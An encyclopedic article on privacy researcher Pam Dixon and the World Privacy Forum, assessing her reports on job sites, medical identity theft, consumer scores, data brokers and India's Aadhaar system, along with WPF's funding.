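# Pam Dixon: founder of the World Privacy Forum and privacy researcher

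## Who is Pam Dixon, and what is the World Privacy Forum?

Pam Dixon is an American author and researcher who studies what companies and governments do with personal data. She founded the World Privacy Forum (WPF), a small nonprofit research group, in November 2003 and has been its executive director since. Her best-known work is a 2006 report on medical identity theft, the use of another person's identity to get medical care or to bill for it. Her later work includes *The Scoring of America* (2014), a report on the scores companies compute to predict consumers' behavior, and a 2017 article on Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system. More recently, she has worked on AI governance, chiefly at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body.

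Dixon or WPF probably wrote most biographies of her. The Federalist Society, an American legal association that has hosted her as a speaker, says that speakers usually supply their own biographies and that it does not edit them. Claims in these biographies that WPF was the first to work on a subject, or that it changed a law, therefore usually come from WPF itself.

### Books, a column and the Monster.com report

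Dixon came to privacy through writing about job hunting. She wrote consumer books about technology for large publishers, including Random House and Wiley, and was the new media columnist for the San Diego Union-Tribune. She also co-wrote *Be Your Own Headhunter Online*, which was one of the first books to discuss privacy on the internet, according to *Is Privacy Possible in a High-Tech Data-Driven World?*, WhatIsMyIPAddress' summary of a podcast interview with her. The summary dates the book to 1993, which may be a little early, since Dixon said in 2001 that she had seven years' experience writing about employment.

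Biographies of Dixon give different counts of her books. The number is eight in World Privacy Forum's *About Us and Contact Information*, from about 2012, and Privacy Conference 2018's *Pam Dixon* (2018). It is nine in Carnegie Mellon University's *Pam Dixon* and World Privacy Forum's *About Us*, from about 2023. The difference is probably due to *Surveillance in America*, a 2016 encyclopedia she edited, which the 2018 conference listed separately from the eight books she wrote.

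While looking into workplace privacy, Dixon found security problems in popular online résumé databases and wrote a 90-page report about them. The report impressed Richard M. Smith of the Privacy Foundation, a research group at the University of Denver's law school, and the foundation took her on as a researcher. She told the podcast that she learned the technical side of privacy there.

The result was *Click, You're Hired. Or Tracked* (Dixon, 2001), a September 2001 report on Monster.com, then the dominant job site, with more than 8.6 million résumés. The report drew on interviews with six former company officials, court papers and contracts, and Dixon's own tests of the site. In one test, she applied for a public relations job on the website of H&R Block, the tax preparer, under the invented name Penny Brigande. The site did not mention Monster. When she went to Monster.com, she found a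 profile and résumé for Brigande already there, and she could open the same profile at Blockbuster and Adecco. Monster ran the recruiting pages of all three companies behind the scenes.

For another test, Dixon used a packet sniffer, a program that records the data passing between a computer and a network. She found that Monster's pages sent the advertising servers of AOL, a business partner, the city and keywords of a user's job search, the jobs viewed, and an identification number for the user's résumé. This happened even when people had reached Monster without going through AOL. Dixon also compared the listings that Monster's student service showed at two San Diego universities within the same half hour. In marketing, advertising and public relations, the service showed 34 jobs to students at the University of California and 19 to students at the smaller Point Loma Nazarene University,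 with 15 in common.

Monster disputed most of this, saying that only the job seeker and the company concerned could see a résumé sent through a client's site, and that it had never sold personal data to marketers without permission. In InformationWeek's *Privacy Group Alleges Monster-ous Breach*, its chief executive, Jeff Taylor, said there was "no privacy breach at all" but conceded that about half of the client companies did not tell applicants of their ties to Monster.

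The evidence in the report is uneven. The Brigande test is good evidence that résumés reached Monster's servers without disclosure, because anyone could have repeated it. It does not show that other employers could read them, which Dixon wrote she could not confirm without access to the employers' side of the database. The claim that executives had discussed selling résumé data rests on former managers who spoke anonymously, one of them about a meeting in 1997. In the AOL case, an identification number points to one person's résumé without naming them, and Dixon worried that even a small leak would let someone connect the number to that person.

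### Privacy law by sector

Dixon did not accuse Monster of breaking any law. A Boston lawyer she interviewed thought that people who post a résumé on a job board waive their privacy, because they want the résumé to circulate. The U.S. Congress had passed no general privacy law for personal data, only separate statutes for particular kinds of records, such as bank records, video rentals and school files. The main one for medicine is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Its privacy rules bind insurers, most health care providers and the contractors who handle records for them. A clinic needs a patient's permission for many disclosures of a diagnosis, and the patient can ask to see the file and have it corrected. But the rules depend on who holds the data, so HIPAA generally does not apply if the same patient types the diagnosis into a commercial website or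 a marketing survey.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 (FCRA) depends instead on what the data is for. It covers reports that help a lender, insurer or employer make a decision about a person, and it gives that person the right to see the file, dispute errors and learn when a report has contributed to a refusal. A company that compiles similar facts only to target advertising can fall outside the law. Dixon regards the FCRA as the first major privacy legislation in the world, and she told WhatIsMyIPAddress that the United States is now among the few countries without a general privacy law like the European Union's. California and other states have passed broader laws since 2018. In most of her research, Dixon looks for people and data that the federal statutes don't cover, such as health records that no clinic holds, or scores that work much like credit scores but give people none of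 the same rights.

### The founding of WPF and its money

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Dixon decided that broad research on privacy was the best use of her time, and WPF grew out of that decision. WPF dates its founding to November 2003, though its tax filing lists 2004 as the year of formation, perhaps because the legal paperwork came later. Its first large project began before the organization existed. In March 2003, Dixon (2003) was already publishing warnings to job seekers under the name The Dixon Report, based on a study funded by the Rose Foundation, a California grantmaker.

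That study, *2003 Job Search Privacy Study* (Dixon, 2003), appeared on November 11, 2003. It examined how job sites collected Social Security numbers and used tracking cookies, and whether the industry's self-regulation was working. According to the trade site Kiosk Marketplace, Dixon spent a year studying about 70 job sites, application kiosks and résumé services. The Sun Journal reported that two established privacy groups, the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, contributed. In the most striking case, drawn from legal documents, a site named HotResumes.com had sold 4,941 résumés or email addresses to another job site. The World Privacy Forum also reported some improvements, with most job sites now posting privacy policies and fewer requiring people to register before looking at listings.

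WPF has stayed small. In 2024 it had two employees and a board of three voting members, including Dixon, according to Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofits' tax returns. WPF took in $504,779 that year and spent $585,391, about three quarters of it on pay and benefits. It could afford the shortfall because it held $1.83 million in net assets, roughly three years of spending.

WPF's income varies widely from year to year. It received $153,033 in contributions in 2020, $1.12 million in 2021, $1.01 million in 2022, and around $450,000 in each of the next two years. This may be partly because WPF is partly funded by *cy pres* awards, which come from class actions, lawsuits on behalf of a large group of people. If paying each person is impractical, a court can send the money to organizations whose work should indirectly benefit the group.

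*In re Google Inc. Street View Electronic Communications Litigation* (Judge Bade, 2021), a federal appeals court decision, upheld one such settlement. Google's camera cars had picked up emails, passwords and other data from unencrypted home Wi-Fi networks. The $13 million settlement fund came to about 22 cents for each of an estimated 60 million people, so the money went instead to nine privacy groups, including WPF, in equal shares after costs. Lawyers took a quarter, so each share could not have exceeded about $1.08 million. That is close to WPF's total contributions for 2022, which suggests the settlement was a major source, but the public copy of WPF's tax return withholds donors' names and cannot confirm it.

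Bade wrote the opinion approving the settlement, but she also wrote a separate one questioning the whole practice because she was not convinced that paying an uninjured third party benefits the people whose data Google took. The awards can also be uncertain. In an earlier Google case, *In re Google Referrer Header Privacy Litigation* (2017), WPF was one of six recipients due to share about $5.3 million until the Supreme Court vacated the ruling that had upheld the settlement. Daily Journal's *Dissent warns Google privacy settlement stretches cy pres too far* recounts that the justices wanted the lower courts to consider first whether the plaintiffs had standing to sue.

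WPF names foundation grants as its other main source of funding, and these overlap with the settlements. For example, the Rose Foundation (2021) gave WPF $100,000 to study the privacy of vaccine passports, and much of the money that foundation gives out comes from settlements. In about 2012, WPF listed its funding sources as grants, settlements and individual donors. By about 2023, it had added general support from corporations and said it had policies to protect its independence. The names of these corporations and the amounts they give are not public. This seems a real gap for a group that investigates companies, although the law does not require WPF to disclose the information.

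### Long reports, then comments and testimony

WPF usually publishes a long report, and Dixon then takes the findings to regulators and legislators as written comments or testimony. She has appeared before Congress, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. In 2007, for instance, WPF testified twice about iPledge, the compulsory registry for people taking the acne drug Accutane. WPF reports that the FDA then asked for substantive privacy changes to the registry.

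WPF spends more on research than on advocacy. In 2024 it spent $216,587 on research and $211,550 on consumer education, such as guides for victims of identity theft, compared with $75,553 on policy work. It told the tax authorities that it does not spend money on lobbying.

Dixon is neither a lawyer nor a technologist by profession, and much of the legal content of the reports comes from Robert Gellman, a privacy consultant in Washington and her most frequent co-author. He trained at Yale Law School and spent 17 years on the staff of the House of Representatives subcommittee responsible for privacy and freedom of information, according to Tech Policy Press' *Robert Gellman*. He also sat on the federal advisory committee on health statistics from 1996 to 2000, according to CFP 2002's *Robert Gellman*. He and Dixon co-wrote the reference book *Online Privacy* (2011) and *The Scoring of America*.

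WPF kept publishing about job sites after 2003, and it credits that work with better oversight of job-site fraud. It also investigated "imposter domains". A 2003 law entitled Americans to free yearly credit reports through one official website, and other companies registered similar addresses to catch people who mistyped or misremembered the name. WPF says its reports led the FTC to take enforcement action. Both claims of influence are plausible, but they come from WPF itself, and regulators often have several reasons to act.

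The better-known Do Not Track proposal came in 2007, when a coalition of nonprofits asked the FTC to have advertisers register the servers they used to track people across the web, so that browsers could download the list and block those servers. World Privacy Forum says it led the meeting that produced the proposal. Browser makers later added a setting that instead sends each website a request not to track, but websites were free to ignore the request and most did. The web's main standards body closed its working group on the subject in 2019 without finishing a standard.

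### Advisory posts and honors

Dixon's early advisory posts were in American health policy. Around 2012, WPF listed her as co-chair of the California Privacy and Security Advisory Board, which reported to the state's health secretary, and as a board member of the Healthcare Information Technology Standards Panel (HITSP), which worked on national standards for electronic health records. A Carnegie Mellon University biography from about 2018 lists both as past positions. She joined the editorial board of *Technology Science*, a Harvard-based journal, in 2015.

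Her later posts are international. OECD's *Pam Dixon*, from 2022, lists her as co-chair of a United Nations statistics group on data governance and legal frameworks, and of a World Health Organization (WHO) working group on data governance. She appears to still hold the UN post. She held it when the Federalist Society advertised a June 2025 event with her, and the OECD's undated profile, *Pam Dixon*, still listed it in March 2026. Her WHO role is less clear. The undated profile lists her as co-chair of a WHO group on research and academia, but the more recent Federalist Society biography lists her only as an adviser to WHO's Health Data Collaborative, which is the safer description.

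Dixon won a Consumer Excellence Award in 2008, and WPF says she was named one of the most influential experts in digital identity in 2021. Her most prominent honor is the Pioneer Award, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, gave her that year. The other winners were Kade Crockford, who had campaigned against police use of face recognition in Massachusetts, and Matt Mitchell, who founded a digital security program in Harlem. EFF (2021) cited Dixon's two decades of documenting how data about people affects their finances, health and identity. It highlighted her Aadhaar research, her work on medical identity theft, and her argument that rich countries write data rules to suit themselves and leave poorer ones to cope. Some of the citation closely follows WPF's own biographies, so it is better evidence of Dixon's standing among privacy advocates than of any particular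 claim about her influence.

Lee Tien, the EFF lawyer who introduced Dixon at the ceremony, found it "mind boggling" how much she had done. In her speech, Dixon described how her views had changed. She considered it a turning point when girls she interviewed while researching Aadhaar in India told her that "they didn't have enough money to have privacy", EFF reported. She said she had also learned from African data protection officials that the law as written can differ from the law in practice, and that it is useful to work with people one disagrees with.

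## What did Dixon find out about medical identity theft?

Dixon published *Medical Identity Theft* on May 3, 2006, when most people thought of identity theft as a problem with credit cards. Dixon (2006) argued that medical identity theft does a separate kind of harm because it usually leaves false entries in the victim's medical records. A bank can cancel the debt when a thief shops with a stolen credit card, but someone whose insurance card is used at a hospital may end up with somebody else's diagnosis as well as the bill.

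Dixon's definition of medical identity theft is fairly narrow and requires that someone use a patient's identity without the patient's knowledge. It excludes a hospital worker who steals patients' credit cards, which is ordinary identity theft, and a doctor who alters a chart to hide a mistake, which is some other fraud. She also left out the case of a cardiologist who allegedly performed needless heart procedures, because the patients knew he was operating on them.

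### How the crime works

In the simpler version of medical identity theft, an impostor goes to a hospital with another person's name and Social Security number or insurance card. Staff treat the impostor and record the illnesses, blood type and prescriptions in a file under the victim's name. The hospital then bills the victim or the victim's insurer. Joe Ryan of Littleton, Colorado, who had no insurance, learned of the crime when a debt collector demanded $44,000 for surgery he had never had. The debts lowered his credit score, and two years later he had lost property and a business.

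Some impostors are relatives. At the University of Connecticut Health Center, a man with AIDS used his cousin's insurance to get about $76,000 of treatment. Staff there said around a dozen people a week tried to pass as someone else.

In the other version, an insider, such as a doctor, a billing clerk or a gang that has bought a small clinic, bills insurers for care that nobody received. A gang first needs patients' details, which cost as little as $100 in one California scheme. It spreads many small claims across many patients, because large claims attract attention, and writes false chart entries to match. It often also changes the patients' addresses and phone numbers so that bills and insurance statements go elsewhere. The clinic closes after some months. Dixon pointed out that insurers can't catch this by comparing bills with treatment records, because the same people have faked both.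 Six people who took over a Miami clinic for about a year submitted $6.5 million in claims, using license numbers that doctors had sold them.

False entries spread because hospitals send records to labs, insurers and other doctors, and each keeps its own copy. Even if the hospital corrects its file, the other copies stay wrong. Dixon thought the National Health Information Network, a federal plan to connect electronic records, would make the problem worse. A false entry made in one city would reach doctors across the country.

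Most of the harm that Dixon documented was to people's money, insurance and reputations. A false drug history or blood type in a medical file could clearly be dangerous, but none of the report's cases of medical identity theft ends in a death, although its subtitle is "the information crime that can kill you". In the closest case, a Florida woman told the FTC in 2000 that an impostor's visits had changed the blood type in her file, which she noticed in time.

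### A psychiatrist's invented sessions

In the best-documented case, a Boston-area psychiatrist named Skodnek billed insurers for therapy sessions that never happened, some with people who were not his patients. To support the bills, he wrote diagnoses of severe depression and drug addiction into their records. When one family member's insurance benefits ran out, he started billing for another. Federal prosecutors took him to court in the 1990s.

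One man learned of his supposed depression after he applied for a job. A woman whose husband was self-employed worried about getting health insurance in the future. Their insurer, Blue Cross/Blue Shield, apparently could not delete the claims from its system. Each victim had to write in to dispute individual records, and the insurer could only add a note that a claim was false, without stating whether the diagnosis was false too. Anyone who read the file later would learn that a session had not taken place, but might still conclude that the person was depressed.

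This is strong evidence of the harm, since it comes from a judge's written opinion, but it doesn't show how typical the case was. Dixon also drew on interviews with victims, investigators, insurers and hospitals, more court cases, government statistics, and records she got under the Freedom of Information Act. She concluded that insiders commit the crime more often than not. That may be true, but prosecutors probably concentrate on large billing schemes. The FTC complaints she quotes mostly describe ordinary impostors, and several people suspected a relative or a former partner. Insiders are also better at hiding the crime, so we can't tell from either the court cases or the complaints which kind is more common.

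### How many victims?

Dixon's best estimate was that 250,000 to 500,000 people had been victims. She also gave a minimum of about 3,500 victims in 2003 and a theoretical maximum of almost 3.25 million. For the minimum, she took the 214,905 people who reported identity theft to the FTC that year and multiplied by 1.8%, the share who reported medical misuse. (This comes to about 3,900.) The minimum counts only people who knew about the crime and complained to an agency that does not handle medical matters. The maximum comes from an FTC survey and covers everyone whose information a thief had used to open new accounts or commit other frauds, such as renting an apartment or giving the police a false name. An unknown share of those cases were medical.

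The report does not show how Dixon got from these limits to her best estimate. She thought medical cases made up about 1.5% to 2% of identity theft, which fits the FTC complaints and a Social Security hotline where the share was 2.1%. Those percentages of the 10.1 million victims in the FTC's 2003 survey come to roughly 150,000 to 200,000 people a year. Her estimate therefore makes more sense as a total over several years, which is how Ambrose explained it to Baltimore Sun readers in *Watch out for medical identity theft*. Dixon called her estimate highly uncertain.

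The FTC published better data in November 2007, from a new national survey. It found that 3% of the 8.3 million victims of identity theft in 2005, or about 250,000 people, had suffered medical identity theft. The World Privacy Forum announced that this affirmed its report. The survey does support Dixon's claim that the crime was common, but its figure covers only one year. If 250,000 people a year were victims, the total over several years was probably well above her upper estimate of half a million. The survey figure is uncertain, because it amounts to about one American adult in 900, and a survey of a few thousand people would find only a handful of victims.

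### Why victims could not clear their records

The FCRA gives victims of financial identity theft a way to correct their credit reports. Credit bureaus must investigate disputed entries, even though they get nearly all their information from lenders and other outsiders. In 2006, HIPAA's privacy rule also let patients request corrections, but a provider or insurer could ignore the request if it had not created the information. An insurer that received a false diagnosis from a hospital could therefore keep using it. Dixon wrote that if credit bureaus had the same exemption, victims could not change their credit reports.

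The exemption had a sensible basis, since an insurer may not know whether a doctor's diagnosis is right. But it fails badly when the doctor is the thief, because then only the thief has to consider the correction.

Victims could also have trouble seeing the records. HIPAA gave patients access to information about themselves, so a hospital could refuse a victim who said the information was about someone else. Dixon knew of two cases in which hospitals had reportedly refused. One was Ryan's. In the other, an acquaintance of a man in Birmingham, Alabama, had run up more than $10,000 in medical bills in his name. The man cleared himself only after a television reporter persuaded the hospital to compare X-rays of the two men's right hands. The chief privacy officer of the insurer WellPoint said, in a news story reposted by the physicians' group PNHP, that the rules might leave victims in a situation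 "where you can't even investigate".

HIPAA also required providers to keep a list of the outsiders they had given a patient's records to, which could have helped victims trace false entries. But providers did not have to list disclosures for treatment, payment or their own operations, which are the main ways false entries spread.

Dixon wanted the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to change the rule so that victims could have false entries deleted and could trace every disclosure. She recommended that patients get one free copy of their records, and that insurers send each customer a free yearly list of the claims they had paid. The list would help even if a gang had changed the billing address, as long as the customer asked the insurer for it directly. She also wanted officials to study how common the crime was and check the planned national network for the same risk, and she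 wanted patients to be told promptly when an organization lost their names and insurance numbers. Some hospitals had begun asking for a driver's license, but she thought this would stop only the least professional thieves, because a gang can bill for made-up visits without sending anyone to the hospital.

### Did WPF name the crime and change the law?

Dixon and Emerson (2017) wrongly say in *The Geography of Medical Identity Theft*, a later WPF study, that WPF coined the term "medical identity theft" in the 2006 report. The 2006 report itself cites a television station's March 2003 story about the Birmingham case, titled "Medical Identity Theft: What's the Deal?" The term also appeared in a February 2006 post about Ryan on the Canadian blog privacylawyer.ca (2006).

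WPF has a better claim to have published the first major report. DeLong (2006), in *Medical Identity Fraud*, forwarded an October 2006 Pittsburgh newspaper story that called WPF the only group to have issued a report on the crime. Government Technology's *Identity Theft Steals Millions from Government Health Programs* calls WPF's report the first study on the subject. World Privacy Forum's *Medical Identity Theft* says that WPF brought the crime to public attention "for the first time". That is an exaggeration, given the earlier news coverage and Blue Cross/Blue Shield's earlier warnings on its website. Dixon's contribution was to define the crime, collect the scattered cases and explain why the existing remedies did not work.

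The California law is a harder case. Since 2003, the state had required organizations that lost certain unencrypted financial data to tell residents. Assembly Bill 1298, in force from January 1, 2008, added medical histories, diagnoses, treatments, insurance numbers and claims records. It also reached beyond health care. An employer with computerized health benefits data might have to comply, according to Mondaq's *California Expands Its Security Breach Notification Law But Rejects Merchant Liability Standard*.

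The law did what Dixon had recommended, and several accounts from the time credit her report, but they are not very independent of one another. SC Magazine's *California breach disclosure law covers medical records* cites Dixon herself for the connection. California Healthline's *Health Care Information Gets Wider Protection Under California Law*, summarizing a San Francisco Chronicle story, says the report inspired the law "in part". The blog flyingpenguin's *California AB 1298* quotes what is probably the same story as saying, more strongly, that the law was written because of the report.

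Goodwin's *California Expands Its Data Breach Notification Law* (2008), a law firm summary, links the bill to "recent reports" of medical identity theft without naming WPF. An assistant to Dave Jones, the bill's author, raised another concern, that Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger's July 2006 order to computerize medical records would lead to more breaches. The WPF report was probably one of several influences on the bill. Delaware and Arkansas also had breach laws that covered medical data.

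WPF may also have had some influence on federal statistics. It suggested changes to the FTC's identity theft survey in response to a November 2005 notice from the agency, and the next survey was the first to count medical cases separately. HHS has kept a public database of medical data breaches since 2009, which also fits the 2006 recommendations, though WPF was not the only group that wanted patients to hear about breaches.

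### Where complaints cluster

WPF repeatedly asked the FTC for the complaints it had received and eventually obtained more than 20,000 from 1992 to 2016. It used 1,521 of them, from 2008 and 2009, to map complaints by city. WPF's *New Medical Identity Theft map* describes this as the first map of its kind. It shows concentrations in California, Phoenix, Chicago and South Florida, but it does not adjust for population, so big cities would stand out even if their rates were no higher.

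For the 2017 study, Dixon and John Emerson, a data designer, used 6,939 complaints made to the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) from 2013 to early December 2017. This time they also calculated complaints per million residents. By that measure, California and New York were less prominent, while a group of southeastern states stood out more each year from 2015. Florida was high in both total complaints and complaints per million residents.

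Dixon and Emerson conclude that medical identity theft is growing and that the Southeast is a hotspot, but the data are weaker than these conclusions suggest. Fourteen states had no complaints in 2013, and every state had some in 2014. The crime is unlikely to have spread that quickly, so much of the early growth in complaints probably came from more people using the complaint system.

The study also selected complaints with filters such as "medical debt" and "debt is not mine", which can catch ordinary billing disputes. One of the ten complaints it quotes is from a woman whose identity had not been stolen. She had been a patient at a Florida hospital and had paid her $5,800 bill. The hospital then charged her $230 for stopping at the emergency room to ask for an address, and collectors pursued her for various sums for more than three years. The southeastern cluster may therefore partly show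 where people have trouble with medical debt.

The study is more convincing about what happens to victims afterward. Some spent one to three years fighting debt collectors. Even if a victim got a false debt removed from a credit report, the collector could sell it to another company, which might report it again as new. In an Ohio case, a thief used information from a stolen wallet to get hospital treatment. The hospital investigated and cleared the victim in writing, but a second collection agency still put the debt on the victim's credit reports.

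Complaints can't show how many victims there are, because many people never discover the crime or never report it. Dixon and Emerson say they don't know whether the shortfall is 5%, 50% or more. Surveys avoid some of this problem but have their own weaknesses. A survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, found a 21.7% rise in medical identity theft since its previous report (Medical Xpress, 2015). About 65% of victims had paid to resolve the crime, an average of $13,500, and only 10% of respondents were satisfied with the outcome. The survey had 1,005 responses, and its funder, the Medical Identity Fraud Alliance, had an interest in drawing attention to the problem. The FTC's estimate of 250,000 victims a year is probably more reliable, but it is for 2005, which is too long ago to show how common the crime is now.

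## What did Dixon's studies of consumer scores and India's Aadhaar show?

In *The Scoring of America*, published on April 2, 2014, Dixon and Gellman (2014) described how companies and public agencies turn personal data into "consumer scores." These numbers predict how a person or household will behave, or rank them by value or risk. Most people had never heard of these scores, and many of the scores fell outside both the FCRA and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending.

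### From data to decision

A company that wants to predict who will stop paying their bills starts with past customers, because it already knows which of them stopped. It looks for facts that were more common among those who stopped, such as a recent move or certain purchases. A statistical model gives each fact a weight and adds up the weights for each new customer. Some models use thousands of facts about each person. The company usually converts the total to a scale, such as 1 to 100, and picks a cutoff. People on one side might get an offer in the mail, and people on the other might get nothing.

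A score can be accurate on average and still be wrong about many of the people it flags. Suppose one application in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a fraud score flags 90% of the fraudulent applications and only 1% of the honest ones. Out of 100,000 applications, it will flag 90 fraudulent ones and 999 honest ones. A false flag does little harm if the company phones the applicant to check, but much more if it refuses the application.

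Lenders' credit scores work in the same way, using data about borrowing and repayment. The difference is that the FCRA's rights apply to the credit report behind the score, and a lender that turns someone down because of a score has to disclose the score. Credit scores were also secret until about 2000, when California passed a law requiring lenders to disclose them to home buyers, and Congress followed in 2003. Lenders went on using credit scores after people could see them, which makes this a useful precedent for Dixon and Gellman.

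### Four kinds of score

The report covers well over a dozen kinds of score, and identity scores are among the most common. Banks and phone companies use them to check that new customers are who they claim to be, by testing whether details such as name, address and Social Security number fit together. Dixon said that people who had recently married or been victims of identity theft could score very low, and might then struggle to open a bank account or buy a cellphone. Someone refused for this reason may never learn that a score was involved.

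Frailty scores use medical information, such as diagnoses and whether a patient can manage everyday tasks, to estimate how an older person will cope with surgery or how much care they will need. Doctors have good reasons to want these estimates. HIPAA protects the score while a hospital or insurer holds it, so the law leaves less of a gap here than it does for the other scores. But a similar score computed from shopping or survey data could circulate among companies that HIPAA doesn't cover.

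Modeled credit scores imitate credit scores without using credit reports. Experian, one of the three big credit bureaus, sold a marketing score called ChoiceScore that helped companies find people who made little use of banks. Experian said these people included widows and military personnel. Such a score could help a bank offer them cheaper accounts or help a payday lender find people short of cash.

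Household clusters sort people into types instead of giving each person a number. The data broker Acxiom had 70 clusters, based on facts such as age, income, marital status and neighborhood. Dixon found a broker advertising a list of "Low End Credit Prospects" compiled from people's Acxiom clusters and recent purchases. Another company let advertisers leave out trailer parks, so residents could miss offers that their neighbors received. Dixon knew of no company that let people see which cluster they were in.

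### What the authors could and could not establish

Dixon and Gellman relied heavily on public documents and vendors' descriptions of their own products. These sources are good evidence that a score was for sale and of what its seller claimed it could do. But vendors exaggerate, and Dixon and Gellman generally could not inspect the formulas, test their accuracy or count the people harmed by a score. Their evidence that the scores were secret is therefore stronger than their evidence of widespread harm.

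They wanted to end secret scores. Anyone who made or used a score would have to publish its name, purpose, scale, inputs and data sources. People would be able to see their own scores and correct the data. The best objection is that criminals could use a full list of a fraud score's inputs to avoid detection. That is a reason to keep some details of fraud scores confidential, but it doesn't apply to most marketing scores.

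The World Privacy Forum (*Scoring of America report in NYT, White House report*, 2014) calls the study the first major report on these scores and says that it coined the term "consumer scores". The study may well have been the first long report on the subject, but Senate staff had already written about scoring products in 2013, and the FTC had already announced a seminar on them. In a later comment to the CFPB, the World Privacy Forum (2023) also described the study as the first report on predictive analytics to examine data brokers' use of AI and machine learning.

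### The Senate hearing on data brokers

Dixon had made part of this argument to the Senate Commerce Committee on December 18, 2013, at a hearing on data brokers. These companies collect and sell information about people they usually have no direct dealings with, and the industry estimated that there were 3,500 to 4,000 of them. The hearing record, *What Information Do Data Brokers Have on Consumers* (2015), includes her example of a list of "rape sufferers" on sale for 7.9 cents a name. She had also found lists of police officers' home addresses and of people with dementia, HIV or genetic diseases. HIPAA did not apply to the brokers' medical lists.

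Dixon told the senators that the list of rape victims had recently been sold, but her evidence was an advertisement. The broker, Medbase200, removed the advertisement after the Wall Street Journal asked about it, and told the newspaper that the list was hypothetical. Dixon also said that nobody knew whether employers or insurers were buying the medical lists. Her clearer example of harm was a retired librarian in Wisconsin with early Alzheimer's disease. A broker had put the librarian on a list of eager elderly buyers, and she lost her life savings after receiving many predatory offers.

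Dixon's claim that employers and insurers could use "pseudo credit scores" without any legal consequence was too strong. Whether the FCRA applies depends on what the data is for, so it can cover information unrelated to credit. The FTC's *What Information Do Data Brokers Have On Consumers* (2013), its statement to the same hearing, cites Spokeo, which compiled profiles from social networks and other sources and marketed them to human resources departments. Spokeo told customers in its terms not to use the profiles for purposes the FCRA covers, but it still paid an $800,000 penalty.

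But the law was easy to evade. FTC staff posed as buyers and found ten brokers that seemed willing to sell data for decisions about credit, insurance, jobs or housing. This is better evidence for Dixon's concern than the advertisements, because it shows how brokers responded when a customer proposed a use the law restricts.

The committee's Democratic staff had investigated nine brokers and found that they sold categories such as "Rural and Barely Making It" and "Credit Crunched: City Families". Acxiom, Experian and Epsilon refused to identify their customers or the specific sources of their data.

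Experian's head of government affairs, Tony Hadley, told the senators in *Experian Testimony* (Hadley, 2013) that the company's data services brought significant benefits to consumers, the economy and society. In a post the same day, Experian (2013) argued for the economic value of "responsible information sharing". This argument has some merit, and the committee's staff agreed that sorting consumers could help them find suitable products. But it is hard to judge whether a company shares data responsibly if it won't name the buyers.

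Dixon called herself a moderate on privacy and accepted some lists, such as those of doctors or teachers. She wanted Congress to ban the worst lists, protect health data outside the health care system, and apply the FCRA to any score that was as accurate as a credit score and had the same effect. She also proposed a national right to opt out, which would let people choose what brokers could sell about them. At the time, people had to contact brokers one by one to opt out, and some brokers charged as much as $1,000.

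### What Washington did next

The FTC held its seminar on scoring in March 2014 and published its own study of nine data brokers that May. It asked Congress to give people access to their data and a way to opt out. Senators Jay Rockefeller and Ed Markey had introduced a bill with similar aims in February, but Congress did not pass it.

Federal regulators came closest to Dixon's proposal in December 2024, when the CFPB proposed treating data brokers as credit bureaus if they sold data such as people's incomes or credit histories, regardless of how the buyer planned to use it. The agency withdrew the proposal in May 2025, so the existing rules stayed in place and people still have few federal rights over marketing scores.

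States have done more. Many of their privacy laws let people opt out of automated profiling for important decisions, such as loans or housing. California has gone furthest on data brokers. Its residents can ask every registered broker to delete their data with a single request, and brokers had to start acting on these requests in August 2026. This is close to the opt-out Dixon wanted in 2013, but it does not let people see their scores or learn how companies calculated them, both of which *The Scoring of America* called for.

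### How Aadhaar became hard to avoid

Dixon studied Aadhaar, an Indian government system that links a 12-digit number to a person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph in a central database. She began her research in 2010, when she was in India as the system was starting. In the resulting article, *A Failure to "Do No Harm"* (2017), published in the Springer journal *Health and Technology*, she argues that India enrolled more than a billion people without first passing a law to protect their data.

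The article mostly compares laws and policies in India, the European Union and the United States. It draws on bills, court orders, official figures and press reports, along with some of Dixon's own observations. She describes women who had kept their families' medical histories in thick paper booklets and now got health care with a fingerprint scan or a mobile phone. Dixon does not say how many people she interviewed or how she chose them, so the fieldwork is more useful as illustration than as evidence of how common a problem was.

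Aadhaar enrollment began in 2010 as a voluntary way to get government subsidies. Two months later, the government introduced a bill to regulate the system, but a parliamentary committee rejected it. The committee worried, among other things, that fingerprint checks could fail for up to 15% of people because so many Indians do manual work. In 2012, an expert group led by a retired judge, A. P. Shah, proposed nine privacy principles. A 2014 bill based on them never reached Parliament.

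Meanwhile, officials found more uses for the number. In 2015, the Supreme Court ordered that Aadhaar remain voluntary and limited its use to certain benefits. In March 2016, Parliament passed the Aadhaar Act, which let the government require the number for subsidies and services. By 2017, people needed it to file taxes and apply for school scholarships. The government also required it for children's midday meals, HIV treatment and help for women leaving prostitution. Dixon considered this last requirement a serious harm because the women had to give up their anonymity to get help.

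Dixon is right that the Act's passage was controversial, but she describes it incorrectly. She writes that it passed as part of a much larger budget act, without its own debate and vote. It was a separate bill, which the lower house debated and passed. The government had classed it as a "money bill", so the upper house could suggest changes but not block it. In her conclusion, she also writes that Indians could not marry or own property without Aadhaar, though neither is among the requirements she lists earlier in the article.

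### Exclusion and consent

The most serious problem the article describes is that people could lose food or fuel because a biometric scan failed to match them. Dixon cites official figures showing that matching failed 49% of the time in the state of Jharkhand and 37% in Rajasthan. She takes the first figure to mean that 49% of Aadhaar holders in Jharkhand could not be matched. That probably overstates the problem, since someone whose first scan fails may succeed on another try. But even a much lower rate would be serious in a program that feeds poor families.

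Dixon uses the term "coerced consent" for cases where people have to agree to a biometric check to get something they need, which seems a fair description of a hungry family's position. *Ethical challenges of digital health technologies*, a separate study of Aadhaar in Indian health programs, found that its use had mixed success because patients feared losing their privacy. It also found that linking Aadhaar to health databases could make it easier to monitor public health.

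### Europe, the United States and Dixon's proposals

Dixon thought the European Union had the best rules. Its General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, treats biometric data as sensitive and generally requires explicit consent to use it. The regulation allows exceptions, including for medical care, but people keep other rights, such as seeing their data and having it corrected.

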